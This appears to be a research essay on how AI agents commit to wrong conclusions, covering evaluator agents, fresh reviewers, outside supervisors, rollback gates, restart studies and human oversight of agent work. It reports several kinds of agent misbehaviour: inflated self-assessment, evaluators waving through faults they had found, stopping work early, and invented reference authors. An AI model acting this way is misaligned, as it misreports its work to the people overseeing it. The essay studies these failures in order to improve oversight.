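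A reviewer can also collect evidence that the author did not have. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which three agents build a web application over several hours. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. The generator had to fix the work if any of the evaluator's grades fell below a threshold.

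Anthropic built this system because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. Using a separate evaluator did not solve this by itself. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then judged them to be minor and approved the work. An engineer spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs, finding judgements that differed from their own, and rewriting its instructions. Anthropic concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

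The evidence comes from individual builds. A single agent, given a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games, produced an application whose games did not respond to the keyboard. The three-agent system produced an application with playable games, at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison can't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the three-agent system also had a planner, a much longer specification and a far larger budget.

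A later build is somewhat more informative because the generator, now running on Claude Opus 4.6, tested its music production program before handing it over. The evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record. One could test how much of the benefit comes from having a second agent by giving the generator the same criteria and browser and asking it to do the evaluator's job in its own context.

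Anthropic also found that the evaluator became less useful as models improved. With Opus 4.6, the generator could reliably do some tasks alone that had previously needed the evaluator, and on those tasks the evaluator only added expense.

### What to give a fresh reviewer

Starting a new context removes an earlier conclusion only if that conclusion isn't reintroduced. Suppose the agent in the Valkey case had handed its work to a new session with this note: "Cause: memory limit too low. Next step: raise the limit." The new agent would have received the diagnosis without the two observations that count against it, and the error would have persisted through diagnostic momentum. A better note would state that the service keeps crashing, that a network check reached the database, and that the application's own connection failed.

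The search experiments offer some support for recording observations without conclusions. Xiao and Yu gave their agents a summary that listed each search and the document it found, but not what the earlier agent had concluded. With this summary, GPT-5.6 Sol probably still left the dead end in nearly every trial, whereas a wrong answer suggested by the user misled it badly. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different questions and outcomes.

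The user had presented that answer as uncertain, so marking a hypothesis as provisional may not be enough. As with second opinions in medicine, it is safer to withhold the hypothesis until the reviewer has written down its own diagnosis.

The evidence is less clear on whether a reviewer should see the original request. In Song's experiment, fresh sessions given the request did slightly worse than those without it, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. But most of the planted errors were wrong facts, contradictions and bugs, which a reviewer can often find from the work alone. A reviewer who doesn't know what the user asked for cannot tell that an agent solved the wrong problem, so the request seems worth including when reviewing agents' work.

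Reviewers also need access to the raw evidence, because any summary leaves things out and nobody can know in advance which log line will matter. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps the complete record of a run outside the model's context and lets the model fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. A reviewer with this access could check whether the agent ever tested the login, even if the handover note did not mention it.

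Finally, the reviewer needs a specific task. Song had a fresh session review a draft of the paper on these experiments, and it found 15 errors. Another session, which concentrated on the references, then found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The earlier session was just as independent of the author but apparently hadn't checked whether the references were real.

Developers sometimes reset an agent's context for reasons unrelated to commitment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic cleared the context at intervals and passed on a structured note. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the resets were no longer needed, though any reset still carries the risk of a bad note.

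### Watching the agent from outside

By the time a reviewer checks a finished run, the agent may already have changed a live system. *Let It Go* (2026) proposes supervision during the run. It uses the term narrative lock-in for an agent's tendency to mistake a fluent, self-consistent explanation for established fact. It argues that corrections from users, critics and reflection steps often fail because they may start from the same false premise.

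Its remedy, Nexus, has three parts. An Observer records what the agent did, a WorldMap keeps the state of the task outside the agent's context, and a Mentor compares the agent's claims with the evidence and intervenes when they don't match. In the Valkey case, the Observer would have recorded the failed login regardless of what the agent wrote about memory, but the Mentor would still have needed to interpret that failure correctly.

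The researchers induced lock-in in four models across eight kinds of task. They report that Nexus can shorten the time agents spend on a wrong path and help them recover, but they call these results preliminary. An ordinary critic with access to the same external record would be a useful comparison, since the record alone might provide much of the benefit.

### Undoing only what depended on the mistake

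Even after an agent abandons a hypothesis, its plans and drafts may still depend on it. Abaskohi and colleagues' system, DeepRewind, withdraws or flags those plans and drafts along with the failed conclusion. It tracks these dependencies in a graph that also links claims to their sources, so it keeps findings that have independent support. In the Valkey case, it would withdraw the plan to raise the memory limit but keep the result of the network check.

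The system also tries to stop bad commitments before they happen. For each proposed conclusion, GPT-4o estimates how far it would narrow the competing hypotheses, how much contrary information it would suppress, and how much work a reversal would take. The average of these three numbers, each between 0 and 1, measures how hard the conclusion would be to undo. GPT-4o also estimates the chance that later steps would expose a mistake. In one mode, the agent may accept the conclusion only if

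difficulty of undoing it × (1 − chance of exposing a mistake) < threshold

The experiments used a threshold of 0.35. Suppose the estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.5. If a later step has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the agent may proceed. If the chance is only 20%, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the agent must keep investigating. The rule is stricter about conclusions that are unlikely to be checked again, which seems right for limiting commitment to earlier outputs.

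With GPT-4o as the research agent, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. When the researchers made the agent start from the least plausible of five hypotheses, the share fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. The reports also became more complete, which suggests that the gate did more than refuse doubtful conclusions. On one benchmark, the share of expected findings in the reports rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The extra steps added about 14% to the running time.

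Abaskohi and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's estimates against known outcomes, so the rule may work for reasons other than accurate predictions. Also, if a plan depends on a wrong conclusion but the system did not record that link in the graph, the rollback leaves the plan in place.

### When restarting pays

A restart removes every earlier conclusion, along with everything useful the agent has learned. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, used 147,002 recorded attempts at software issues to estimate whether the benefit of restarting outweighs this loss. Their simulated monitor scored each attempt after 20,000 tokens and stopped the unpromising ones. Another recorded attempt at the same issue then replaced each stopped attempt, using the remaining token budget.

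Continuing was better in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and stopping rule, meaning that it either solved more issues without using more tokens or solved as many with fewer tokens. Seven combinations were ties. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 28.7% of issues when it always continued and 20.7% when the monitor restarted the lower-scoring half of its attempts.

One reason is that the monitor could not identify which attempts were going wrong. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue, it ranked them correctly about 50% of the time at 20,000 tokens, no better than chance. In the largest collection, this rose to 54% at 40,000 tokens and 56% at 60,000, when only 23% of attempts were still running. Monitors can score much higher if researchers pool attempts at different issues, because they can do well by identifying the hard issues.

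In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from a model's internal activations after a single round. Stopping the flagged runs saved up to 60% of tokens while letting about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded continue. They tested small models on crafting and shopping tasks. The same doubt applies here, since part of the signal may be the difficulty of the task.

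Restarts also fail because attempts at the same issue tend to end the same way. In the largest collection, the correlation between their outcomes was about 0.80. If half of all attempts succeed, the formula for correlated misses implies that a new attempt after a failed one succeeds only

(1 − 0.80) × 0.5 = 10%

of the time. If most failures came from an unlucky guess early in the run, new attempts would succeed far more often. Some issues may, however, lead every attempt to the same wrong guess, as in the SREGym problem where two agents tried repeatedly and never inspected the faulty frontend. A restart with the same model is a poor remedy for that kind of commitment too.

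An example shows how bad a run has to look before a restart makes sense. Suppose that for one particular issue, a new attempt takes 50,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, and that tests reveal whether it succeeded. Starting again until an attempt works then takes 50,000 / 0.5 = 100,000 tokens on average. The current run has used 20,000 tokens and needs 30,000 more. If its chance of success is c, finishing it and restarting only if it fails takes

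30,000 + (1 − c) × 100,000

tokens on average. With c = 0.4, that is 90,000, so the agent should continue even though a new attempt has a better chance. With c = 0.2, it is 110,000, and the agent should restart. The break-even point is c = 0.3.

The comparison leaves out the 20,000 tokens already used, so continuing at c = 0.4 is not escalation of commitment. The earlier work matters only because it leaves less to do. To justify a restart, a monitor would have to lower the estimated chance from 50% to below 30%, and the monitors that Srinivasan and colleagues tested could not do this at 20,000 tokens. A fixed budget makes restarts even less attractive. With 75,000 tokens in total, restarting after 20,000 leaves 55,000, which is too few for a replacement run that needs 60,000, although the full budget would have covered it.

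### What to carry into a restart

Restarts look better when the new attempt can use some of the old work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped runs that a small monitor predicted would fail and gave the replacement a full new budget. In one version the new agent started from scratch, and in another it could inspect the earlier run's code changes and switch them on or off. The changes were off at first, and the instructions described them as unverified. The new agent saw none of the earlier reasoning.

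The table gives the share of issues solved when the monitor's threshold allowed it to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded:

| Model | No restarts | Restart with nothing | Restart with the old code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

For Qwen3.6-27B, much of the difference came from false alarms. When the monitor stopped a run that would have succeeded, the new agent failed 27.5% of the time if it started with nothing, compared with 8.8% if it had the old changes. The changes also helped with runs that really were failing. The new agent rescued 28.9% of those runs with the changes and 20.2% without them.

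Restarting with the old changes used 43.8% more tokens than never restarting, and restarting with nothing used 18.2% more. Some of the extra tokens were used to let the old run finish its edits before it was stopped. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of restart the same number of tokens, perhaps by allowing a second restart with nothing. The test set had 100 issues with five runs each, so the 5.2-point gain for Qwen3.6-27B means 26 more successful runs out of 500.

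Wang and colleagues gave the new agent code from the old run rather than a long written summary, because such summaries seemed to anchor it to the old run's faulty reasoning. Their main comparison did not include these summaries, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Code can also mislead, since a patch to the wrong file reflects a wrong hypothesis. But the new agent can check a patch, unlike a written summary, by running the tests with and without it.

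### People who review agents' work

Human reviewers face a long record in which little is relevant. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer in each of 96 web-agent runs. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were evidence. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The HANSEL tool picks out the pages that the agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, the reviewer can see this and correct the search on the spot. In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced time and effort on tasks that participants completed correctly, but it's unclear whether it helped them catch more mistakes. A tool like this also shows only pages the agent visited, so if the agent never opened the decisive page, the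 reviewer won't see it either.

People can review work faster without judging it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors sooner. It also made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Kämmer's students showed a similar pattern when their list of diagnoses lacked the right one.

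People may also check less than they realise. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they mostly made spot checks and relied on rules of thumb. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on. In preliminary research with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight, so asking reviewers whether they checked carefully is a poor way to find out. The paper's main experiment instead recorded where 36 people looked while a coding agent gave them output that was correct, visibly broken or wrong without any obvious sign.

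Reviewers often see the conclusion before the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, instructed participants to read the claim, then the AI's verdict and certainty, then its explanation, after which they could choose to open the evidence. A participant who followed this order was like a physician who reads a colleague's diagnosis before meeting the patient.

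No published study seems to have tested whether people judge an agent's work better when they see the evidence before the agent's conclusion. The closest result is from Everett's trial, where physicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own did at least as well as those who saw it afterwards, but that AI was more accurate than the physicians. A test on agents could give all reviewers the same task and evidence, and have a randomly chosen half record a judgement before they see the agent's conclusion. It would need to include many runs where the agent was right, because reviewers who become more sceptical may also reject more correct work.
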